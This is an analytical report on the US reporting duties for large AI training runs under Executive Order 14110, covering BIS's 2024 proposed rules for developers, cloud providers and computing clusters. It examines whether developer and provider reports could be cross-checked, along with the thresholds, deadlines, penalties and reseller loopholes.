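# Developer and Cloud-Provider Reporting of AI Training Runs under Executive Order 14110

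## The order's three reporting duties and what a cross-check needs

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the US Department of Commerce to gather reports on very large AI training runs, some from the companies that train the models and others from the cloud companies that rent out the servers. In a very ordinary case, however, only the developer would have reported the run, leaving the government no second report to check it against. Suppose that an American company with American owners trains a model on rented servers in Ohio and uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the order's main threshold. Under the rules that Commerce proposed in 2024, the company reports the run. The firm that owns the servers does not, because it has to report training runs only for foreign customers. If the servers form a large enough cluster, their owner does report the cluster's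 existence, location and computing power, but not who rents it or for what.

### The three duties

All three duties come from section 4.2 of the order. The first, the developer report, required companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to keep the government informed about their training activities, the protection of their models and the results of safety tests. The order uses this term for a large general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and could perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. The order applied this duty to "companies" without mentioning nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that wrote both proposed rules, later proposed limiting it to a "covered U.S. person" in its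 developer proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) of September 11.

The order itself limited the provider report to foreign customers. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person deals with them to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. At a minimum, the report had to give the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. If a foreign reseller rented capacity from a US provider and sold it on, the provider would also have to obtain a report from the reseller on any such run by the reseller's own foreign customers and submit it to Commerce.

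The third report, on clusters, concerns equipment. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power. These three items would be the same whether the cluster stood idle, served fifty customers or spent half a year on a single model.

### Compute, rented machines, and who is foreign

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run, whereas a cluster's capacity is measured in operations per second. BIS proposed to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. A party that counted the pair as one would get half the figure for the same run.

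In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds for models and clusters. It also observed that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The kind of cloud rental at issue is legally called Infrastructure as a Service. The provider proposal, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), takes its definition of the term from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. The provider supplies processing, storage or networking, and the customer runs software it chooses on it. The customer typically controls the operating system and applications, while the provider controls most of the hardware. A customer may rent all or part of a machine.

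This division of control largely determines what each side can know. The provider can see who opened the account, who pays, which chips it has assigned and for how long, but it does not necessarily know what program the chips are running. The January text reflects this difficulty, since it would require each provider to describe to Commerce the tools it uses to detect a training run of the relevant kind.

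US persons are US citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they live, entities formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. A Canadian engineer who lives in Seattle is therefore a US person, and so is the Tokyo branch of a Delaware corporation. A separate company that the corporation forms under Japanese law, with its offices in Japan, is a foreign person, even if the corporation owns every share.

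The two proposals define a US person in nearly the same words. The January text includes "any person located in the United States", which can mean a company because that text defines a person as an individual or an entity. In September BIS added the word "individual" in brackets. A company formed abroad with premises in California would therefore seem to be a US person under the January wording but not under the September wording.

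Ownership also matters, which is why the company in the Ohio case needed American owners. Under the January proposal, a cloud account is exempt from the rule if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. An American company with one large foreign shareholder does not qualify for this exemption.

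### What a cross-check needs

Section 4.2 does not instruct anyone to compare the developer's report with the provider's, so the drafters did not set themselves the test that follows. It is still a fair test of what the reports could be used to verify, beyond simply collecting information.

A cross-check compares two reports on the same training run. The reports must come from parties with separate records and interests, and they must share enough detail for an official to see that they describe the same run. A run is cross-checkable if such a comparison is possible, and it is a single-report run if the government hears from only one independent party.

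Counting documents is not enough. A company that trains a model in its own data center would file a developer report and a cluster report, and both would come from the same company and the same records. A foreign reseller's report that a US provider passes on to Commerce carries two names, but the provider may have added nothing of its own. (It could do so: it has its own record of how much capacity the reseller took.)

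It is harder to ensure that a developer and its cloud provider have separate interests than that they keep separate records. In one of the January proposal's examples, a US company invests in a foreign one, partly through credits for the US company's own computing infrastructure, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. The US company would have to report this. It would have its own usage records, but also a stake in its customer's success. Its report would still have value, though less than one from a provider with no stake in the model.

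The Department of Commerce proposed that the provider's report include, among other things, the customer's name, the expected start and end dates of the run, an estimate of the operations used, and the model of the chips. The proposed requirements for developers were much less specific. Under the September proposal, a developer would first notify BIS of a planned or current run and then answer questions that BIS would send. The first topic listed for these questions, activities related to training, is broad enough to cover dates, operations and the name of the cloud provider, but the proposal does not commit BIS to asking for any of the three. Whether the two reports could be compared field by field would therefore have depended on the questions BIS chose to send.

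Suppose that they could. There are still three different facts that a match might establish, and they are not equally easy.

The easiest fact to cross-check is whether a run took place at all. For this, the provider's report matters most when the developer's is missing. If developers are the only source, the government cannot distinguish a concealed run from one that never happened. A provider's report would let it do so, even if every figure in the report were rough.

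Establishing who ran the training run takes more information. The provider knows who holds the account, but the holder may be a shell company or someone acting for another party. The identification rules in the January proposal address this problem by requiring names, means of payment, internet addresses and beneficial owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the press release for the proposal, likens them to the "know your customer" checks of other industries. A developer report in the same name would confirm the identity, but a developer that hides behind a shell company is unlikely to file one, so matching names guards against mistakes better than against concealment.

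The amount of compute is the hardest of the three, and a calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Let a provider rent out 25,000 chips for 100 days, each chip capable of at most 10^15 operations per second. One hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the most that the customer can have performed is

25,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 2.16 × 10^26 operations.

That maximum is more than twice the threshold of 10^26 operations, but no real run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the run used about 8.6 × 10^25 operations and falls below the threshold, while at 50 percent it used about 1.08 × 10^26 and falls above. The provider's rental records are the same in both cases. The government could use them to refute a developer that claimed more operations than the maximum. But a developer with something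 to hide would claim fewer, and the records are of little help against such a claim unless it is absurdly low.

The developer can calculate the true figure from the size of the model and the quantity of training data, but the developer's figure is the one that needs checking. Agreement between the two reports would not prove much by itself. The January proposal asks the provider for an estimated number of operations, and the simplest way for a provider to get an estimate is to ask the customer. If it does, its report only repeats the developer's figure. Splitting a run between two providers makes checking even harder, since neither provider's records cover the whole run.

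### What was in force, and when

The order, the survey and the two proposals differ in legal force, and only some of them ever obliged a company to report anything.

| Date | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Directs Commerce to require developer and cluster reports, and to propose a rule on provider reports |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS issues a survey to AI developers | Mandatory for the companies surveyed |
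| January 29, 2024 | Commerce publishes the provider proposal | Proposed rule, open for comment until April 29; no duty to report |
| September 11, 2024 | BIS publishes the developer and cluster proposal | Proposed rule, open for comment until October 11; no new duty to report |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump rescinds the order | Ends the presidential directive behind the reports |

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until Sunday, January 28, 2024, to act on both the developer and provider duties. BIS issued its survey on the Friday before, and the provider proposal appeared on the Monday after. By the deadline, Commerce had to *require* reports from developers but only *propose regulations* for providers. So within three months of the order, developers were obliged to report, while providers could choose whether to comment on the proposal. In *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations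 on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, the law firm Steptoe told clients at the time that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations on industry.

The survey covered companies that were developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later confirmed that it had used the survey to collect information under section 4.2(a). The quarterly reports it proposed in September 2024 were separate and would have begun only with a final rule.

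*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress dated July 9, 2026, states that Executive Order 14148 rescinded Executive Order 14110. The briefing explains a newer order, issued in June 2026, that asks developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. It mentions neither of the 2024 proposed rules, and the rescission did not by itself determine their formal status. An agency can leave a proposed rule pending after the president who asked for it has left office, and each of these two also had a basis outside Executive Order 14110. The September proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that no executive order can repeal. The January proposal also carried out a 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers, although its training-run report came from Executive Order 14110 alone.

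The order by itself required nothing of cloud providers. They had to report only under a final Commerce rule in force. Without such a rule, there were no required provider reports to compare with developers' survey answers.

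## What developers had to report

Developers' survey answers were the only reports on training runs that anyone had to file under the order. Their content was based on the three items that the Biden Administration listed in section 4.2(a)(i).

A company had to report its current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from tampering by capable attackers.

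A model's weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company therefore had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. The owner and possessor can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights on another firm's servers.

The safety tests were "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Under the order, they were to be based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four dangers: that the model would make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy and spread itself. They also had to describe what they had done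 to make the model safer. This duty did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had never tested for biological risks could truthfully answer that it had no results.

This list does not expressly cover where training took place, who owned the servers or how many operations the training used. The order uses the operation count only as a threshold for deciding which models are large enough to be subject to reporting.

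The order refers to "companies" without limiting their nationality, so it would cover a French company training a model in France. BIS proposed covering only U.S. persons, but it defined "company" broadly to include universities, research centers and any other organized group of persons.

BIS also added an item that is not in the order's own list. Its Federal Register notice attributes four items to section 4.2(a)(i), the last of which is other information on the safety and reliability of models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns. This item is broader than anything in the order's list and would have let BIS ask about matters the order leaves out.

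### The proposed procedure

The proposed regulation, 15 CFR 702.7, would require a covered U.S. person to notify BIS if it conducts a training run of more than 10^26 operations or plans to do so within six months. The requirement applies to a run of that size for any AI model, although BIS explained elsewhere in the notice that it had dual-use foundation models in mind. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that BIS tied the duty to technical criteria instead of trying to identify the dangerous models in advance. This makes sense because the duty begins before training, when a company can estimate the size of the run but may not know what the model will be able to do.

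The company e-mails its notice on April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15. The proposed regulation requires the company to identify activities planned for the next six months, and BIS's explanation also includes activities from the quarter just ended. BIS then sends questions, which the company must answer within 30 calendar days. The proposal sets no deadline for BIS to send the questions.

If BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS can repeat this step until nothing is missing. BIS may also ask the company to clarify its answers. The company then has seven days to respond, though it may request an extension. These steps are more likely to catch missing answers than false ones, because an official can easily see that a company skipped a question but not that a figure is wrong.

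After a notice, the company must email BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it has no large run to report. After seven consecutive affirmations of this kind, it may stop emailing until it has something to report again.

The affirmations let BIS learn something from a company's silence, but only if the company has already filed a notice, since other companies owe no affirmation. A company that has filed would find it harder to hide its next run, because for almost two years it would have to miss an expected e-mail or send a false one.

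### A run from April to November

Suppose BIS had finalized the proposal without changes and the rule had applied throughout 2025. On April 3, an American company decides to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations on rented servers. It trains the model from August 1 to November 20 and does no further large runs. The dates of BIS's actions are invented, and the company's deadlines follow from them.

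| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | First notice, because training will start before October 15 |
| May 1 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 31 | Answers due |
| June 10 | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| June 24 | Revised answer due |
| July 1 | BIS asks for a clarification |
| July 8 | Clarification due |
| July 15 | Second notice, with training still to begin |
| October 15 | Third notice, with training under way |
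| January 15, 2026 | Fourth notice, for the quarter in which training ended |
| April 15, 2026, to October 15, 2027 | Seven quarterly affirmations of no activity |

In the answers due in May, the company can only describe its plans, because there is no model yet. It can report test results only in a later round of questions. If BIS sent its questions on January 30, after the fourth notice, the answers would be due on March 1, more than three months after training ended. The company might have released the model by then, and the rule would not have stopped it. As Steptoe (2024) told clients in a note on the September proposal, BIS could have collected data but not required any particular safety measure.

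If the company instead decides on the run on April 16, starts it on May 1 and finishes on July 10, its first notice is due on July 15, five days after the run ends, because it had no such plan on April 15. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, raised this problem in its comment to BIS. It asked for prompt notice of unplanned runs, for example within one business week, and warned that the fixed dates could tempt developers to start risky runs just after reporting.

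Industry groups wanted fewer reports. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed a report every six or twelve months and 60 days to answer questions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports. Their complaint about the workload may well be fair, but with one report a year, due each January 15 and covering the next six months, the government would first have heard of the April-to-November run eight weeks after it ended.

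### The provider, the site and the operation count

The regulation required the quarterly notice only to identify the company's activities, so the notice did not have to name the cloud provider, the place of training or the number of operations. Steptoe concluded that it could be "fairly general" and need not follow a standard format. BIS could infer from the notice that the company expected to exceed 10^26 operations, but not whether the figure was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times as much.

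Any more specific details depended on BIS's questions. These had to cover the subjects listed in the order and the one BIS added, but could go beyond them. Developers would probably have disclosed the training site, since it is hard to describe the physical protection of a training process without describing the building. A developer that kept its model weights on rented servers might have named the cloud provider when asked who possessed them. The number of operations used in training does not fit clearly under any of the required subjects, but BIS would very likely have asked for it.

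Two of the groups that commented on the proposal wanted to reduce this discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommended requiring developers to report the hardware they used for training. MIRI proposed a separate topic covering the location, capabilities, usage and security of computing clusters. Both requests suggest that the proposal did not already guarantee this information.

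Developers would also have needed a common method for counting the operations they reported. SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, told BIS that developers calculate compute in different ways. It recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on after BIS issued its January survey.

If BIS asked for all three facts and got them, it could first compare them with the developer's earlier answers. In the example, a company that announced 2 × 10^26 operations in May and reported 9 × 10^25 in January would need to explain the difference. This comparison would help catch careless errors, but a developer could pass it by reporting false figures consistently.

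If the developer names a site in Ohio, BIS can look in the cluster reports for a cluster there and calculate whether it is powerful enough for the run, though the reports do not identify the tenant.

The best evidence would be in the developer's own files. BIS notes that the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. A cloud provider's invoices are in effect the provider's account of the rental, even when the customer holds them. But the proposed regulation contains no inspection procedure, and BIS would first need a reason to look at a particular company.

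Test results are harder to check than the items above because a cloud provider normally has no record of them. Accurate results can also mislead. The Future of Life Institute imagines 100 biology experts testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. The model improves their results by an average of 10 percent over other methods, but ten experts improve by 20 percent and another ten don't improve. A company that reported only the average would omit the 20 percent gain, which is the most worrying result. The institute therefore wanted BIS to collect raw data and anonymized profiles of the testers, including their financial ties to the developer. It also proposed a confidential channel through which a company's staff could contradict its reports.

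### The January 2024 survey

BIS has said little publicly about the survey it sent, which its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls a "pilot survey". Its September notice does not name the recipients. According to Wilson Sonsini, major AI developers and compute providers responded. BIS could still have surveyed only developers, since some large cloud companies also develop models. Wilson Sonsini's account does not show that BIS asked any provider about its customers' training runs.

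Officials gave only an outline of what developers had to report. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power and about their safety testing, as the law firm Akin reported in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated on January 29 that developers now had to share this information and report large computing clusters, but did not mention a survey. A legal commentary on Mondaq connected the reporting requirement to the survey only after BIS had disclosed the survey in September, and presented the connection as an inference.

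The most specific clues come from SIIA's comment, which suggests revisions to the questionnaire. It indicates that BIS collected scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance, and asked about evaluations for dangerous capabilities. SIIA also objected to a focus on the concept of a "pause" in development or deployment, and it wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. BIS had apparently asked when a company would stop and who had a say in it. SIIA's remarks on counting compute suggest that the survey may also have asked for operation counts, but this evidence is weaker because a company needs a count anyway to know whether it is above the threshold. The comment does not mention a question about cloud providers.

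By the end of October 2024, companies had reported to the government on all the main subjects. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had notified the department of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters capable of such training.

### How many companies, and what they risked

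This announcement is hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate, published the month before, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The estimate covers models and clusters together, so some of the 15 may have owned large clusters without training large models. Zero is plausible for models, since BIS believed that hardly any model in use had reached the threshold, but it is less plausible for clusters unless every cluster companies had reported fell below the proposed cutoff. BIS did not explain why its range was so wide after months of mandatory survey responses.

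BIS expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, the lowest average the estimate allows. Five companies would have averaged 1,000 hours each. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calculated the 333-hour figure but took it as the most that BIS expected of any company. The Chamber's members thought even 333 hours too low for four quarterly reports, which would need work from engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers.

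The reports would have stayed confidential because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from publishing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. CCIA and the Chamber still asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA thought e-mail too insecure for such material. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps details of a model's defenses from attackers. It also means that a cloud provider that could have spotted a false report would never see it.

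The proposed regulation has no penalty clause of its own. It would have joined BIS's existing survey rules. Those rules, like the January survey, rest on section 705, under which anyone who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A knowingly false answer can also be a crime under the general federal false-statements statute, which carries up to five years in prison.

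A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations, so any deterrent comes from the threat of prison. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the omission was willful or that the company knew its answer was false. A developer that honestly calculated 9.5 × 10^25 operations for a run that actually took 1.05 × 10^26 would have committed neither offense, and BIS would not have received a notice.

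## What cloud providers had to report

A foreign company that made the same miscalculation on servers rented from an American cloud provider would not have had to notify BIS, because the September proposal covered only U.S. persons. Under the January 2024 proposal, its provider might have had to report the run instead, but no provider ever had to do so. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

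Commerce's draft regulation, 15 CFR 7.308, uses the term "covered transaction" for a deal that a provider must report. Its definition is broader than that of Executive Order 14110, which refers to a foreign person who "transacts" with a US provider "to train" a model. The limit to foreign persons came from Executive Order 13984.

### From the contract to the report

Suppose the rule had taken effect unchanged. A Canadian company with no American office or owners rents 25,000 chips from a US provider for 100 days, from June 1 to September 8. During the negotiations, its engineers tell the provider that they will train a language model using about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The two sides sign the contract on March 3.

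The provider must report the deal within 15 calendar days, by March 18, and certify that the report is true, correct and complete. If Commerce asks for more information on April 1, the provider has until April 16 to answer. If the provider discovers on April 20 that it named the wrong owner, it must file a corrected report by May 5.

After that, the provider does not have to report on this run again unless Commerce asks. The draft regulation does not require a report when training starts or ends. A provider must correct a report only if it was inaccurate when filed, so an honest estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 in March would not need correcting if the run took 1.3 × 10^26. An American developer, by comparison, would have sent BIS a notice every quarter while the work continued.

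The 15-day reporting period starts from the transaction or from the provider's "knowledge" of it. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), a law firm's note, repeats both starting points but doesn't specify which applies. Presumably the later one does, since a provider might learn what a contract was for only after a deadline counted from the transaction had passed.

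The draft regulation goes beyond the order by defining a covered transaction as one that "results or could result" in the training of a model of the relevant kind. Anyone who rents 25,000 chips for 100 days could train a very large model on them, even if they only plan to run an existing model for paying users. On a literal reading, the provider would have to report that rental too. Commerce's example of the investment in computing credits suggests a narrower reading, because the US company there has reason to believe that the foreign company *intends* to train such a model. Under the broad reading, Commerce would receive more reports, but each would be weaker evidence that anyone had trained a model, and Commerce would have to check with the provider whether training had taken place.

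A transaction can also become reportable after it starts. In another example, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the planned model doesn't meet the technical conditions. The transaction becomes covered when changes during training give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them.

That example depends on the phrase "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". The foreign client does not have to rent or operate the servers. The phrase would also cover an American agent who rents capacity for a foreign principal, if the cloud company knows about the principal.

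In Commerce's last example, Corporation A, a U.S. person, trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in a building that belongs to its landlord, Corporation C. Corporation A must report the run and Corporation C need not, although Corporation C has separate records, such as the electricity the machines consumed. Commerce does not state in the example that Corporation A sells cloud services, but the duty in 7.308 falls only on cloud providers. A firm that trains models to order but does not rent out servers could therefore not be sure whether it had to report.

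### What the report contained

The order required cloud providers to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. In its introduction to the proposal, the Department of Commerce added little to this minimum. It spelled out identity as the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and asked the public what else providers should report.

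The draft regulation itself would require considerably more than the introduction mentions, including the estimate of operations. The table lists the required items and the most likely source of each for a provider that reports shortly after signing a contract.

| Item in the report | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Name, address and beneficial owners | The customer, with checks by the provider |
| Means and source of payment | The provider's billing records |
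| Email address and telephone number | The customer |
| IP addresses used to access or manage the account, with dates and times | The provider's logs |
| Estimated number of operations | The customer's plans |
| Expected start and completion dates | The contract and the customer's plans |
| Training practices, including the type of AI chip | The provider for the chips, the customer for the rest |
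| Security policies for model weights | The customer |
| Security incidents in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other major damage | The customer |

(The wording on chips is garbled. It asks for "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators", which presumably means the model of the main accelerators, or AI chips.)

The timing makes the estimate of operations much less useful. On March 18 the Canadian company has not yet used any chips, so the provider can only calculate a maximum or copy the customer's figure. Commerce could get an estimate based on the provider's own measurements only by asking again after September 8. It would have had the power to ask, at least where it saw a national security concern, but the proposal does not require it to.

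Commerce estimated that a report would take a provider 20 minutes on average. That seems plausible for the customer's name and payment details, which the provider already has on file, but less plausible for four years of security incidents at another company. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from trade associations, objected that providers do not readily have access to customers' training or cybersecurity practices. The objection is convincing for those two items, since a provider could get the information only by sending the customer a questionnaire. Commerce would then receive the foreign developer's own account, submitted by an American company. That account would still be useful because no other rule required the foreign developer to give one.

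### Knowledge and what a provider can see

A provider has to report only what it has "knowledge" of. Commerce borrowed the definition from its export controls, where knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that a fact exists or will come to exist. Commerce can infer this awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning them. "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning as "knowledge".

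In the case of the Canadian contract, the provider has positive knowledge if the customer's engineers describe the training run in an email to the sales team. If the engineers say nothing, but their company has announced a new model for the autumn and asks for tens of thousands of training chips in a single network, the provider is probably aware of a high probability. If the sales manager tells the staff never to ask large foreign customers about their plans, that instruction is evidence of willful avoidance. A provider that asks, receives a plausible lie and has no reason to doubt it seems to have no knowledge and therefore no duty to report.

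Commerce asked for comments on "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, but it did not propose any.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another law firm's summary, concludes that the reporting duty imposes significant monitoring obligations on providers. The draft regulation itself would require a provider to describe its detection procedures and tools in an annual certification, but would not order it to watch its customers' workloads. A provider without any such tools would have to disclose this in each certification. Commerce could assess the provider's compliance and recommend improvements.

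Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let providers develop ways to recognize a large training run and measure its compute. Unlike rental records, usage data could show whether the Canadian company's chips ran at 40 or 50 percent of their maximum, or at least narrow the range. They add that a provider cannot establish what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Methods for classifying workloads also still need to withstand customers who try to disguise their workloads.

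The trade association BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, told Commerce that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for. BSA has an obvious interest in a lighter duty, but its claim about what providers can do today is compatible with the researchers' view that they could probably develop this ability. The knowledge standard would not have forced providers to develop it, since lacking a detection tool does not in itself count as avoiding facts.

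Industry groups proposed relying on customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized firms such as web hosts and data centers, wanted to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. BSA wanted to place any reporting duty directly on the customers. Either change would make compliance much easier but remove most of the value of a provider's report, because a foreign developer that wanted to conceal a run would certify that there was none.

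The penalties for providers were far heavier than the $10,000 fine and one year in prison that a developer risked for withholding its report. The January proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign threats. A provider that fails to report or files a false report faces a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the Canadian contract is worth $120 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be $240 million. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

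Commerce also expected to use civil penalties for unintentional violations. A provider could therefore be fined for forgetting to send a report that it knew was due, whereas developers can be penalized only for willful violations. BSA asked Commerce to drop the criminal penalties. But even the largest fine gives a provider no reason to learn more about its customers than the knowledge standard requires, and it may lead the provider's lawyers to prefer that the sales team know less.

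### Resellers and subsidiaries

Many customers rent through a reseller rather than from the company that owns the servers. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents the 25,000 chips from the US provider and sublets them to a Korean developer on March 3. The reseller must report to the US provider by March 18, and the provider must pass the report to Commerce by April 2, within 30 days of the transaction.

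These deadlines can conflict. If the reseller learns only on April 10 that the Korean company is training a large model, it has until April 25 to tell the provider, whose deadline passed on April 2. Commerce would probably have fixed this in a final rule.

The order required US providers to prohibit foreign resellers from supplying the service unless they reported. The proposal is less strict, requiring a provider to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its foreign resellers comply. If the provider finds evidence that a reseller has not complied, it must notify the reseller and ask for written proof of compliance or of a remedy. It must suspend the service only if it later finds that the problem persists, and the suspension lasts until the reseller gives adequate assurances.

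BSA pointed out that a provider cannot see into a reseller's environment. A reseller in Singapore might divide its chips among forty customers or give them all to one, and the US provider's account records would look much the same. The provider could measure how heavily the chips were used, as with any customer, but could not tell who was using them. Commerce did not know how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat this as confidential business information. It assumed that roughly half of US providers had at least one. The annual certifications would have given Commerce a list of foreign resellers, which it could have used to identify large ones that had never reported a run.

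An American developer might also rent from the Singapore reseller. The order does not require a report in that case, because no foreign person is training a model. The draft regulation is less clear. The US provider has made a deal with a foreign person, the reseller, and the deal could result in a large training run. If the provider knew of the run, it would have to report under a literal reading of "by a foreign person".

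Commerce counted American resellers as providers. Executive Order 13984 defines a provider as any US person that offers Infrastructure as a Service, whether or not that person owns the machines. A reseller in Texas with a Korean customer would therefore report directly to Commerce. If resellers had not counted, the Korean company could have rented through the Texas reseller, and the owner of the servers would have seen an American customer. Including resellers made it uncertain how many businesses the rule would cover. Commerce estimated between 25 and 1,837, but the upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud capacity.

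The definition covered foreign branches of US providers but excluded their foreign subsidiaries, because those subsidiaries are not US persons. Several businesses that commented on an earlier notice in 2021 had argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond Executive Order 13984, and Commerce agreed.

The Canadian company could thus avoid a provider report by renting from an American provider's subsidiary in Dublin, if the subsidiary owns its servers. If the subsidiary rents servers from its American parent and then rents them to the customer, it appears to meet the definition of a foreign reseller and would have to report through the parent. Whether Commerce received a report could therefore depend on which company in the provider's corporate group owned the servers and signed the contract.

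### How providers would sort their customers

A provider has to know which customers are foreign before it can report them. The proposal therefore required each provider to run a Customer Identification Program, a written set of procedures for establishing who its customers are. According to *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the provider collects a minimum of data from every customer but verifies identity only for foreign customers and for accounts with a foreign beneficial owner.

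The provider first asks each applicant for enough information to determine whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If an applicant claims to be a US person, the provider must use reasonable diligence to check the claim. If the applicant or an owner is foreign, the provider must verify their identities with documents, other sources or both, normally before it opens the account. It keeps the records for at least two years after the customer closes or last uses the account. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome to collect and verify.

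Providers objected that the division would not save them much work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a provider has to verify every customer to be confident that any one of them is not foreign. Commerce had estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. Banks review customers for other purposes, so the comparison may overstate the cost. Even $4,500 would be trivial for a training run on a $120 million contract. The burden would come from the many small accounts, which the proposal covered because it was also meant to catch hackers who rent servers under false names.

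An individual who holds less than 25 percent of the customer can still be a beneficial owner through "substantial control", and Commerce asked for comments on how to define that term. The definition can determine whether a customer has a foreign beneficial owner at all. For example, a listed Japanese company with thousands of small shareholders might own all of a Delaware company. No individual would hold 25 percent, so the Delaware company would have a foreign beneficial owner only if someone abroad, perhaps the Japanese company's chief executive, substantially controlled it.

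Even when a customer's foreign ownership is clear, it can be unclear whether a provider must report its training runs. For example, an American start-up might have a founder who is a Canadian citizen, lives in Toronto and owns 30 percent of the company. The start-up's account is not exempt. But a covered transaction must be by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, and the start-up is a US person training the model for itself. On the report form, providers are to give the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that Commerce wanted such runs reported, but the definition of a covered transaction does not plainly include them.

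The proposal also let providers with an approved program against abuse of their services apply for an exemption from the identification program. An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign customers' large training runs, but would not have had to follow the prescribed procedure for finding out which customers were foreign.

If a customer and all its owners are American, as with the company in Ohio, the process ends once the provider has established this. The provider has nothing to report, even if it knows that the customer is training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce asked whether it should require providers to use secure methods to delete the data they had collected on such accounts.

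## Computing-cluster reports and the size thresholds

The owner of the Ohio servers would still have had to report the servers themselves if they formed a large enough cluster, because section 4.2(a)(ii) of the order applies regardless of who the customers are. A cloud provider that had only American customers and trained no large models itself would have owed only this one of the order's three reports. (The January 2024 proposal would also have required such a provider to run a Customer Identification Program and certify the program to Commerce.) Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* accordingly describes the September 2024 proposal as a requirement for cloud providers as well as developers.

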